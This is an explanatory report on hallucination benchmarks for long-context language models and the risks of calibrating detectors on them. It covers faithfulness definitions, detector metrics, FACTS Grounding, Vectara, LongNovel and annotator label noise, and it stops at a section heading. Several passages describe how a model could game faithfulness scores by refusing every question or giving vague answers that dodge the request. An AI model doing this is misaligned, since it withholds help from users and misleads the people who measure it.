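# Hallucination benchmarks for long-context language models and the risk of calibrating against them

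## What hallucination means here, and what calibrating a detector involves

A hallucination benchmark is a public collection of documents, tasks and labels for measuring how often a language model writes something that its source document does not support. Long-context benchmarks use documents many pages long, and the task is usually to summarise the document or answer questions from it. Researchers use some of these benchmarks to rank models by how many errors they make, and others to test detectors, which are programs that score how likely a response is to contain a hallucination.

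A labelled benchmark can also be used to calibrate a detector. A company that runs a language model on its own documents has to decide how high a detector's score must be before somebody looks at the response, and it wants to know how many errors the detector will miss. It needs labelled examples for both, and these are slow and expensive to make for long documents. So the company may use a public benchmark as a stand-in for its traffic, meaning the requests, documents and responses that pass through the deployed system. How well this works depends on details that a headline score doesn't show, starting with what the benchmark's makers counted as a hallucination.

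### One contract, four responses

Machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source text, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Summarisation researchers then used it for content that the input document does not support, and later work extended it to any fluent but factually wrong statement. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a narrower definition that counts only confident errors, so a model that admits it does not know has not hallucinated. In their audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues, 35% defined the term that way.

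In summarisation, a hallucination is content that the source document contradicts or does not support. This definition is also the useful one for a system that works from a supplied document. A response is faithful when the document supports everything in it. Faithfulness is separate from factual correctness, which is whether the response is true of the world, regardless of what the document contains.

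For example, a supply contract might contain these three sentences: "This agreement begins on 1 March 2026. Either party may terminate it on 30 days' written notice. Disputes go to the courts of England." An assistant might write any of the following.

| Response | Relation to the contract | Faithful? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either party can end the agreement on 30 days' written notice. | Supported | Yes | Yes |
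| Either party can end the agreement on 90 days' written notice. | Contradicted | No | No |
| Disputes go to the courts of England, where the final civil appeal is to the UK Supreme Court. | Unsupported but true | No | Yes |
| Disputes go to the courts of England, where the final civil appeal is to the House of Lords. | Unsupported and false | No | No |

The House of Lords lost that role in 2009, so the Supreme Court sentence passes a check for factual correctness. It fails a check for faithfulness, although a client might find the information useful. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) found that labellers who apply one criterion where a benchmark intends the other make errors mostly in one direction.

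A response can be faithful to its source and still be false. If the parties later agreed on 60 days in a letter that never reached the assistant, the response about 30 days would be faithful but wrong. A response can also be true and contradict its source. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model that answers a question about his address by saying that Holmes is fictional and has none.

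*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced names for contradicted and unsupported content. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from it. The notice period of 90 days is intrinsic, while both sentences about the final appeal are extrinsic. The paper's annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinated content in 73% to 79% of the summaries from four systems of the time, and in 77% of the sentences written by BBC journalists. The journalists' sentences were introductions to the articles, so they included background that the body left out, and the researchers presumed them true. The systems' extrinsic additions, by contrast, were wrong more than 90% of the time. "Extrinsic" therefore does not mean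 "false", because it covers a journalist's helpful context as well as a model's invention.

Not every benchmark uses the word this way. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call a generation extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and their "intrinsic" also covers content that the input neither supports nor contradicts. Under these definitions, the same House of Lords sentence could fall into a different category. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that differences in results across benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions.

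Benchmarks also differ in the unit they label. Maynez's annotators labeled spans, marking the offending words. A claim label applies to one checkable statement. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a language model split 130 summaries of novels into 3,158 claims, about 24 per summary, and readers judged each one. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) labels both sentences and whole responses in its benchmark, TRIVIA+. Annotators labeled sentences as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (for remarks that make no claim relevant to the question), and each response then received the strictest label given to any of its sentences.

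That last step is common, but it discards a lot of detail. A summary with one bad claim among 24 is 96% faithful by claim count, but at response level it is labeled a hallucination, just like a summary that is wrong throughout. Smaller units also help annotators agree. In the annotation studies for *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for judging long summaries, judging finer units such as clauses cut the standard deviation between annotators' faithfulness scores from 18.5 to 6.8.

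### How long is long, and why length makes checking harder

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 500-word page is about 670 tokens. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Faithful* that contracts frequently have 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, or about 22 to 45 pages. The novels in *FABLES* average 121,467 tokens, or about 180 pages. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, the last being about 300 pages.

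Papers on this subject use "long" for different lengths. The documents in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) are book chapters that average 5,101 tokens, or eight pages. When Chen's team sorted TRIVIA+ by length, the long group began at 5,000 characters, which is less than two pages. A result about long documents may therefore not apply to a 40-page contract.

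Long documents are hard for people to check because ruling out a claim can mean reading everything. A reader can confirm that a contract allows termination on 30 days' notice by finding one clause, but has to check every page to confirm that nothing in the contract supports a statement. For *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues reduced this work by hiring people who had already read the novel for pleasure, yet judging five summaries of one book still took about 11 hours and cost $200. Half of the unfaithful claims needed indirect reasoning to refute because no single sentence in the book disproved them. *LongEval* surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarisation and found that 73% reported no human evaluation of the models' summaries.

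The first problem for programs is their input limit. Older detectors accept 512 tokens, which is less than a page, and many newer ones accept about 8,000. If the termination clause comes after the cut-off, the detector never processes it. Liu and He's team built a test set of documents averaging 17,500 tokens and planted errors in half of the responses. A detector with an 8,000-token limit had to truncate 95% of the samples and caught 6% of the planted errors. The team's own detector, which accepts 32,000 tokens, caught 55%.

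Even with a bigger input window, a claim can be hard to check if its evidence is scattered over many passages. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) found automatic checks less reliable on dense claims that resemble many parts of the source. The position of the evidence can also matter. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to about 80% for facts halfway through the text, while Gemini-2.5-flash extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth.

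Length also does not affect all the models that do the checking in the same way. *LongNovel* (2026) asked models to spot hallucinated summaries of fiction and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries and the share of clean ones that a model classifies correctly. Between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.755 to 0.670, while DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 0.785 to 0.830. With 100 summaries at the longest setting, those figures have margins of seven to nine points either way, so neither change is well established, but there is no sign that every model gets worse.

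Longer inputs can also produce more errors for a detector to catch. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, made up answers about things absent from the documents 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% of the time at 128,000. The rate also rose for most of the other models compared.

### Reading a detector's scores

Suppose a detector has scored 100 responses between 0 and 1, and someone has labelled each one hallucinated or clean. The numbers below are invented.

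| Detector score | Hallucinated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Prevalence is the share of responses that contain a hallucination, which is 20% here. The threshold is the score above which the system flags a response. A threshold of 0.6 flags the top two rows, which contain 16 hallucinated responses and 8 clean ones.

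Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags: 16 / 20 = 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of clean responses that it flags: 8 / 80 = 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are hallucinated: 16 / 24 = 0.67. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 0.73.

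Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Raising it to 0.8 lowers the false-positive rate to 0.025 but also lowers sensitivity to 0.50. Lowering it to 0.4 raises sensitivity to 0.90 but also raises the false-positive rate to 0.25. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the detector without choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. Counting 1 for each pair in which the hallucinated response scores higher and 0.5 for each pair in the same row gives a total of 1,442, so the AUROC is about 0.90. Random guessing would give 0.50.

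Sensitivity is calculated from the hallucinated column alone and the false-positive rate from the clean column alone. Precision and F1 use both columns, so they change with the prevalence of hallucinations even when the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. Chen and colleagues found that the F1 of six detectors was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on contexts above 5,000 characters than on those below 1,000. This is probably mainly because longer contexts are harder to check, but a different share of hallucinations in the two groups would also shift F1.

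Calibration means using labelled examples, called the calibration set, to turn a detector's raw scores into something a person can act on. People use "calibration" for two different tasks.

One part of calibration is setting the threshold, which requires a rule as well as data. Of the thresholds above, a team that wants the highest F1 would choose 0.6, while a team that can tolerate false alarms on no more than 5% of clean responses would have to choose 0.8 and miss half the hallucinations. Choosing a threshold is difficult even within a single benchmark. For the detectors that gave graded scores, Chen's team chose the threshold with the best F1 on the test set. They acknowledged that this may inflate the results, and explained that the hallucination rate differed between their validation and test data.

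The other job is making scores behave as probabilities. A score is calibrated in this sense if, among all responses that score *p*, a fraction *p* are hallucinated:

P(hallucinated | score = *p*) = *p*.

The detector in the table is badly calibrated in the middle of its range. Of the 14 responses that scored around 0.5, only 2 were hallucinated, or 14%. The usual fix is to convert the scores, mapping 0.5 to 0.14, 0.7 to 0.50 and so on. Because the conversion keeps the responses in the same order, the AUROC stays at 0.90, and an alarm flags the same 24 responses if its threshold is converted too. A team that only wants an alarm therefore doesn't need the conversion, but a team does need it to tell a reader "one chance in seven that this summary contains an error", or to add up scores to estimate how many errors went out last month.

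### A firm sets its alarm

A firm might use an AI assistant to summarise long contracts for people who mostly won't read the originals. The firm has a detector and a few lawyers who can check flagged summaries against the contracts. It has no labelled traffic because nobody has compared a batch of past summaries with the contracts line by line. So it downloads a public benchmark, runs the detector on 100 of the benchmark's responses, gets the results in the table above and sets its threshold at 0.6. In a month with 1,000 summaries, it now expects the detector to flag 240, of which 160 contain real errors, and to miss another 40 that contain errors.

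Those expectations rest on a chain of substitutions:

1. Documents: the benchmark's documents stand in for the firm's contracts.
2. Responses: text that particular models wrote under particular instructions stands in for the assistant's summaries. Its errors may be organic, which means that a model made them while trying to answer normally, or planted, which means that somebody edited them in or told a model to get something wrong.
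3. Labels: the benchmark's verdicts stand in for those of the firm's lawyers. They may come from human annotators, from a record of where the planted errors are, or from a judge, which is a language model or trained classifier whose verdicts serve as labels.
4. Scores: the detector's scores on benchmark responses stand in for its scores on contract summaries.
5. Threshold: the firm's rule, in this case the highest F1, turns the benchmark's scores and labels into the number 0.6.
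6. Later traffic: the firm applies 0.6 to next month's summaries and to those of the months after. Some methods attach a formal guarantee to this step, usually on the assumption of exchangeability, which holds when reordering the calibration and later examples would leave their joint probability unchanged.

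## What the benchmarks ask models to do and how they score them

The firm in the example needed responses that somebody had already labelled. Many of the best-known hallucination benchmarks consist only of documents and requests, so there are no responses to label until somebody runs a model on them.

### Ranking models and ranking detectors

Some benchmarks rank models on the responses they write. The benchmark's makers supply documents, requests and a scoring procedure, the model under test writes responses, and usually a judge scores them. FACTS Grounding, which Google launched in December 2024, works this way, as does the hallucination leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software.

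Other benchmarks rank detectors. They include documents, responses and a label for each response, and researchers score a detector by how often its verdict matches the label. *LongNovel*, from August 2026, and TRIVIA+ are benchmarks of this kind.

Every row of a calibration set needs a document, a response and a label. Only a detector benchmark can supply all three as it stands, and only if its makers release them. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 860 public prompts with their documents, but no labelled responses. The team collected human labels for 402 responses and used them to choose the judges' instructions, but kept that set private. Vectara keeps even its articles private. *LongNovel*'s data are public, so it is the only one of the three that a firm could download and use for calibration as it stands.

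A firm could still build a calibration set from the FACTS prompts by running its own assistant on them and asking its lawyers to label the responses. The responses would then at least come from the model the firm uses. But the lawyers would have to do all the reading, and a firm with thousands of contracts on file might as well have them label responses about those contracts instead.

### What the model has to do

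The simplest task is summarization. Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a concise, factual summary that uses only the article, draws no inferences, keeps the article's tone and runs to no more than a fifth of its length. Until late 2025 its leaderboard used 1,000 articles. By then the best models' scores had bunched together, so Vectara replaced them with a set of more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine, finance, sport and politics. About half are classed as low in complexity, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and half as high, such as a manual's account of how an electronic device chooses its boot mode.

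FACTS Grounding has more varied tasks. Human writers composed each prompt from a document or set of reviews found on the web, a request, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. One document of about 1,600 tokens explains how American appeals courts have interpreted a spending law that affects marijuana prosecutions, and the request is "What did the first circuit conclude?" According to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), 32% of the requests ask the model to find a fact and 30% to find something and summarise it. The rest ask for explanations, comparisons, pros and cons, or summaries. Medicine accounts for 29% of the prompts, law for 22%, technology for 19%, finance for 18% and retail for 11%.

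The writers had to avoid requests that needed creativity, specialist knowledge, mathematics, logical reasoning or a judgement about the author's tone. Jacovi and colleagues checked every prompt by hand and threw out unreadable scanned documents. These choices are sensible for a leaderboard because they isolate faithfulness from other skills, but they also exclude much of what a contract assistant has to handle. For example, answering "If we gave notice on 3 March, when does the agreement end?" needs arithmetic, and some contracts in any large archive are bad scans.

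A model can also face a question that its document does not answer. The supply contract gives no interest rate for late payments, so an assistant asked about the rate should reply that the contract doesn't mention one. FACTS Grounding doesn't test this, because its writers had to choose requests that the document could satisfy. Vectara gives models a set phrase, "I am unable to summarize this text", to use when an article's content is missing or unreadable, but it mainly tests summaries.

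*Not All Needles Are Found* directly tests whether models recognise that information is absent from a text. The researchers took Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, about two million tokens of connected fiction, and summarised it piece by piece to fit each length they wanted. They inserted invented facts about the characters so that a model could not answer from memory of the novels. Each model then answered quizzes of 30 questions. Some asked for an inserted fact, some for a conclusion that followed from the facts, and some for things the text never mentioned. On the last kind, the model earned a point only if it recognised that the information was missing.

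### One bad claim, and answers that avoid the question

FACTS Grounding scores the whole response. A single informative claim without support in the prompt makes the response inaccurate, while greetings and other remarks that need no support do not count against it. Vectara also gives one verdict per summary. Its detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. (A low HHEM score is therefore the bad one, the reverse of the detector in the worked example.)

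In FACTS Grounding, judge models first decide whether a response addresses the request well enough. A response that does not is ineligible and counts as inaccurate. In the original version, which used three judge models, a response was ineligible only if all three agreed. Without an eligibility rule, a model could score well by writing very little. For example, if asked why revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports that reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell.

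The rule lowered the first nine models' average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points, but that was enough to move Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The rule also means that a model with 70% on FACTS Grounding did not necessarily hallucinate in the other 30% of its responses, because some of those may have been faithful but unhelpful.

When a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara's leaderboard excludes that article from the model's hallucination rate. It reports the share of articles the model did summarise as a separate answer rate. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

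These rules can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In an invented example, two models each receive 1,000 documents, 100 of them hard. Each hallucinates on 90 of the 900 ordinary documents. One also attempts the hard documents and hallucinates on 40 of them, while the other refuses all 100.

| Scoring rule | Attempts everything | Refuses the hard documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations as a share of answered documents, as Vectara counts | 13% | 10% |
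| Faithful and useful responses as a share of all documents, as FACTS Grounding counts | 87% | 81% |
| Responses without a hallucination, refusals included | 87% | 91% |

The assistant that refuses scores better under the first and third rules and worse under the second. Its 90% answer rate would also keep it out of Vectara's chart. This is a reasonable safeguard, but a reader who saw only the hallucination rate would not know why the assistant was missing. Prevalence also depends on whether refusals count in the total. For this assistant, it is 10% among answered documents and 9% among all responses.

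Questions about absent information use the third rule, which is the easiest to exploit. *Not All Needles Are Found* points out that a model refusing every question would score 100% for faithfulness. A faithfulness score is therefore informative only alongside the model's accuracy on questions that the document does answer.

### The scores, and what Google and Vectara keep private

In December 2025, Google extended FACTS with *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which combines four benchmarks. FACTS Grounding v2 keeps the original prompts but uses new judge models with revised instructions. The other three test factual correctness on trivia questions that a model must answer from memory, questions that need a web search, and questions about images. The overall FACTS Score is the unweighted average of the four benchmark scores.

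That average can mislead anyone who wants a model to summarise contracts, because knowing a lot and keeping to a document are evidently separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro came first overall among 15 models with 68.8%, but fourth on Grounding with 69.0%. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, led on Grounding with 74.2%, though it scored lower on the trivia questions (63.2% against 76.4%). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on Grounding and only 30.7% on trivia.

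The Grounding scores have margins of about two points either way, so second, third and fourth place (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) are effectively tied. The lowest score was 29.3%, for o4-mini. These results are for the models of late 2025 and can't be compared with the first version's, where the leader scored 83.6%. The prompts are the same, but the judges changed and the two published tables share no models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from stricter judging and how much from weaker models.

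Vectara's new articles also produced much higher hallucination rates than the old ones. In the first results, from around the same time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6% of Vectara's articles and on 31% of the prompts in FACTS Grounding. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, documents, judges and treatment of unhelpful responses, and neither percentage is an estimate of how often the model would get a firm's contracts wrong.

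Both organisations withhold material so that developers can't train on the test. FACTS Grounding has 860 public prompts and 859 private ones, and a model's score is its average over both sets. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, holds the private sets and runs the models itself. Because the source documents came from the web, some were probably in the models' training data anyway. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the requests are new and that answering new questions about familiar documents is a normal use of a language model.

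Vectara withholds the full set of articles. This protects the ranking better, but outsiders cannot check the company's verdicts, which come from a product it sells. They also cannot check how closely the legal articles resemble contracts.

### How *LongNovel* made its labelled summaries

*LongNovel* contains 6,354 summaries with their sources and labels: 5,354 for training detectors, 400 for validation and 600 for testing. The sources are English book chapters from the older BookSum dataset and 29 Chinese novels. The test set is roughly half Chinese and half English. Its sources are about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long, with 200 summaries at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones.

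The clean summaries were mostly based on human-written ones. For the Chinese novels, one annotator summarised a passage of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens and two others revised the summary. BookSum already had human-written chapter summaries. The researchers joined neighbouring passages until they reached the target length, joined the matching summaries, and had Gemini 3 Pro compress them to between 900 and 1,500 words. If an automatic check found the compressed version inconsistent with the human one, the model generated a new one.

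The hallucinated summaries came from two sources. In the first, GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o wrote summaries normally, two other models scored each summary for consistency, and a third gave the final verdict. This produced organic hallucinations and some clean summaries. In the second, models rewrote human summaries to plant eight types of error, such as a wrong number, a reversed relationship or events in the wrong order. Every summary has a consistency score from 0 to 5, and scores from 0 to 2 count as hallucinated. The labels also name the types of error and explain them.

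By design, half of the test summaries, 300 in all, are hallucinated. The published counts imply that 156 of these contain planted errors and 144 contain organic ones, assuming that every rewritten summary counts as hallucinated and every compressed human summary as clean. Summaries with planted errors make up 61% of the hallucinated ones at 32,000 tokens but 40% at 100,000. A detector's score could therefore change between those lengths because the kind of error changed, even if length itself had no effect.

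Authorship is another possible shortcut. About 70% of the clean test summaries are compressed versions of human-written summaries, whereas nearly half of the hallucinated ones are unedited output from three models. A detector could gain some accuracy by recognising how those models write, without finding any errors. The paper has no test that would rule this out.

Two researchers checked 204 of the 600 test summaries and agreed closely, scoring 0.902. But they saw each hallucinated summary beside a clean counterpart, which makes an error much easier to notice. A lawyer checking an assistant's summary has no clean version to compare it with.

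Training on the benchmark made detectors much more accurate. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.568 at 16,000 tokens, where guessing would give 0.5. Training only on the summaries from the judging route raised this to 0.577, while training on the full set, which included the planted errors, raised it to 0.773. *LongNovel* attributes the gain to the quality of the planted examples, but the full training set was also nearly three times as large, and about half of the hallucinations in the test set came from the same rewriting method. The result shows that a detector can learn to catch this benchmark's planted errors, but it is weaker evidence that the detector would catch an assistant's own mistakes.

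Detectors also missed some kinds of error far more often than others. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. That would be a problem for contracts, where a summary can get every figure correct and still put the right to terminate before the obligation to give notice. The researchers leave open whether their findings apply outside fiction.

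If a detector gave no valid score, the researchers counted the response as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's balanced accuracy fell from 0.525 at 16,000 tokens to zero at 64,000 because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary of the novel instead of checking the one it had. The zero means that the model had stopped doing the task, whereas a zero from valid scores would mean that every verdict was wrong and that reversing them would make the detector perfect.

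### How much text the benchmarks actually contain

A benchmark's longest document can be much longer than its typical one. FACTS Grounding allows documents of up to 32,000 tokens, or 48 pages, but the average is 2,500 tokens, or under four pages. The table converts tokens to pages at the rate for English, so the page counts for *LongNovel*, which is half Chinese, are approximate.

| Benchmark or test set | Source length in tokens | Approximate pages |
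|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 2,500 on average, 32,000 at most | 4 on average, 48 at most |
| Book chapters in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* | 5,101 on average | 8 |
| Documents in *Fast and Faithful* | 17,500 on average | 26 |
| Vectara's articles | 32,000 at most | 48 at most |
| *LongNovel* | Four groups, averaging 15,800 to 100,200 | 24 to 150 |
| *FABLES* | 121,467 on average | 180 |
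| *Not All Needles Are Found* | 12,800 to 1,000,000 | 19 to 1,500 |

A 30-page contract would be one of the longer documents in FACTS Grounding and close to the shortest in *LongNovel*. A firm that calibrates on all of a benchmark like FACTS Grounding is mostly calibrating on documents a few pages long.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and each model family has its own. The longest sources in *LongNovel* average 100,200 tokens with Qwen3's tokenizer and 139,700 with GPT-4o's. A detector with a limit of 128,000 tokens could process one of these sources at the average length whole under the first count, but would have to cut it under the second.

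### What length and position do to the errors

Vectara divided its articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rose with length. Longer summaries may be part of the reason. The prompt allows a summary up to a fifth as long as its article, so the limit is 200 words for a 1,000-word article and 4,000 words for a 20,000-word article. If models use the extra room, their summaries contain more claims, and one unsupported claim can be enough for a summary to fail. The comparison does not separate this effect from the effect of reading a longer article.

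This leaderboard and FACTS Grounding also give only one verdict per response, so neither can show where the errors are or whether they are concentrated towards the end of long outputs. Measuring that requires labels on individual sentences or claims.

*Not All Needles Are Found* offers more control over the source text. The researchers varied the text's length in ten steps up to each model's limit and placed a paragraph of invented facts at ten different depths. Gemini-2.5-flash retrieved the facts almost perfectly up to a million tokens, and Deepseek-v3.2-chat did so up to 128,000. Claude-4.5-haiku retrieved 79% of the facts across all lengths and 68% at its limit of 175,000 tokens. On questions that needed an inference, its accuracy fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle of the text and recovered towards the end, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". Some models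 show this pattern and others barely do, so a benchmark result for one model is poor evidence about where another will fail.

The same experiment tested the common advice to tell a model not to make things up. The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer when the text did not state one. The stricter prompt added an instruction to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was absent, ending with "Don't make it up."

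For ChatGPT-5-mini at its limit of 272,000 tokens, the stricter prompt raised correct handling of absent information from 73% to 90% but lowered retrieval of facts that were present from 89% to 72%. Accuracy on inferences fell even more, from 88% to 68%. The researchers call this loss a "safety tax". It was smaller when averaged over all lengths, with retrieval falling only from 96% to 90%. Among the other models, Deepseek-v3.2-chat improved its handling of absent information from 87% to 91% with hardly any loss of retrieval, while Claude-4.5-haiku and Gemini-2.5-flash barely changed.

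Part of the gain may come from the wording of the standard prompt, which gave the model no approved way to report that something was missing. A model that offered its best guess was to some extent following instructions. The experiment still matters for calibration, because a firm can change its assistant's error rate and mix of errors by adding one sentence to a prompt. The assistant's responses may then no longer resemble those collected for a benchmark under a different instruction.

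For the study's more dramatic claim, the researchers scattered ten facts through the full-length text in nine different patterns. With the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini retrieved all ten when most were near the two ends and none when they clustered around the middle. The paper reports a probability of about one in 100,000 that chance would produce such a difference. But the calculation treats the ten answers from each quiz as independent trials, and the researchers ran only one quiz for each pattern and prompt. A problem with a single run could make all ten answers fail together.

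The researchers also argue that scattering the facts harms models regardless of position. Their main evidence is that Claude-4.5-haiku got at most 20% of the inference questions right when the scattered facts were near the ends, where position should have helped, but averaged 48% at the same length when the facts were together. If the quiz had ten such questions, a model with a true accuracy of 48% would get two or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. The idea is plausible but needs testing with repeated quizzes before anyone relies on it. It matters for contracts, where a definition on page 2 can change the meaning of a clause on page 40.

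The position of text affects detectors as well as the models they check. In *LongNovel*, most models detected hallucinations less accurately when the summary came before the source in the detector's prompt than when it came after. A firm that calibrates its detector with one order and deploys it with the other changes the detector's scores.

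## Labels from human annotators

Several benchmarks rely on people to decide which responses contain hallucinations. Human labels are usually the most trusted available, but a yes-or-no label doesn't show how annotators reached it, and a small difference in their instructions can reverse it.

### Three sentences about Gettysburg

Chen and colleagues use an example to show how the four sentence labels in TRIVIA+ are combined into one verdict on a whole response. The source passage gives the place and dates of the Battle of Gettysburg and describes it as the battle with the most casualties in the American Civil War, often called the war's turning point. Asked when the battle took place, the model answers in three sentences. The first gives the right dates and the third calls the battle the turning point, so both are labelled "supported". The second mentions "over 50,000 casualties", a figure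 that is not in the passage, so it is labelled "not mentioned". The verdict is based on the strictest sentence label, so the whole answer is unfaithful.

Historians usually put the casualties at about 51,000, so the sentence is true. The answer also gives the correct date, which is all the question asked for. The final label doesn't show that the sentence is true or that the date is correct.

Before choosing a label, annotators highlight the phrases in the source that support or contradict the sentence. Much of their guidance deals with borderline cases. "The company handles fulfillment logistics" is supported by a text in which the company will "pick, pack, ship", because it is a fair paraphrase. An answer that calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar is not supported if the article doesn't give his job title. Annotators may look up general terms online, but not facts about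 particular people, dates or events. If the article itself is wrong and the answer repeats the mistake, the answer is supported. When two labels seem equally apt, annotators choose the harsher one. Another team could reasonably decide several of these cases differently, and its labels would then differ from Chen's even if nobody made a mistake.

### What voting can and can't fix

Chen's team trained 18 annotators in two rounds and audited their work. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. For about a third of the data, two people labelled each response. If they disagreed, the team added two more annotators, and if fewer than three of those four agreed, it added another two. The team then used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate from their pattern of agreement with the others, and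 dropped several annotators. Three people labelled each of the remaining responses. The team decided the label for each sentence by majority vote. For responses with three independent votes, Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

If annotators made their mistakes independently, two people who are each right 77% of the time would be right in about 92% of the cases where they agreed, even with only two labels to choose from, and more often with four. The 89% is lower than that, so the annotators tended to make the same mistakes. Extra votes don't help much with shared mistakes. When two annotators both overlooked an error, they agreed, so under the escalating procedure nobody else looked.

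The strictest-label rule can also magnify small error rates. Suppose 2% of sound sentences still have a wrong label after voting. A sound answer of three sentences then has a 6% chance of being labeled a hallucination, and a sound summary of 20 sentences has a 33% chance.

Many summarisation benchmarks ask annotators for one verdict on the whole summary instead of one per sentence. In principle, a single unsupported sentence should still fail the summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators apply that rule. They had five language models judge every sentence, then checked whether the human verdicts followed the worst sentence or the average. In AggreFact-Other, a collection of summaries with human labels, the average fitted better for all five models. In two other human-labelled collections, it fitted better for three of the five.

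In 40% of the AggreFact-Other summaries that people had labeled faithful, all five models flagged at least one sentence. An annotator rechecked 28 of the flagged sentences and found 22 unfaithful. The corresponding shares in the other two collections were 2% and 7%. Zhang and colleagues got their clearest statistical result on a fourth benchmark, HaluEval, but its hallucinations were generated on purpose by a model, so that result is weak evidence of how people judge. The evidence from human labels still suggests that some annotators pass a summary when most of it is right.

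### Do some wrong labels do more harm than others?

Chen's team also released four deliberately worse sets of labels for TRIVIA+, each with a target of 15% wrong labels. One set uses the verdicts of a language-model judge. Two others restore annotator votes that the majority had overruled, one using the votes of selected annotators and the other using votes picked at random. The errors in these three sets depend on the example, because they fall on responses that a person or a model misjudged. The fourth set flips labels at random.

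The first two result columns below are for a detector that the team fine-tuned on each set of labels and then tested on clean labels. The last column is for a prompted detector that the team scored against each set as if its labels were correct.

| Labels | F1 after training on them | Accuracy after training on them | F1 when scored against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.727 | 0.692 |
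| Judge's verdicts | 0.643 | 0.701 | 0.929 |
| Selected annotators' overruled votes | 0.638 | 0.698 | 0.682 |
| Overruled votes at random | 0.632 | 0.684 | 0.636 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 | 0.613 |

According to the paper's introduction, example-dependent noise harms detectors significantly, in contrast to random noise. The training results only partly support this. Example-dependent labels lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.3 points, while random flips did not lower it. But random flips lowered F1 as much as anything else did, and the paper's discussion reports no significant difference between the two kinds of noise. With 645 test responses, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Example-dependent noise may be worse for training, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

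The last column matters more for calibration, because a team also treats the labels in a calibration set as the truth. The prompted detector uses the judge's prompt with three worked examples added, and it looked almost perfect when scored against the judge's verdicts. Random flips made it look worse than it was. The selected annotators' overruled votes hardly changed its score. Chen's team suspects this is because people's mistakes fall on borderline responses, where the detector also errs in both directions and the errors cancel out. Knowing that 15% of the labels are wrong therefore isn't enough, because the same number of wrong labels can raise or lower a detector's score depending on which responses are mislabelled.

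### RAGTruth, and what a second reading found

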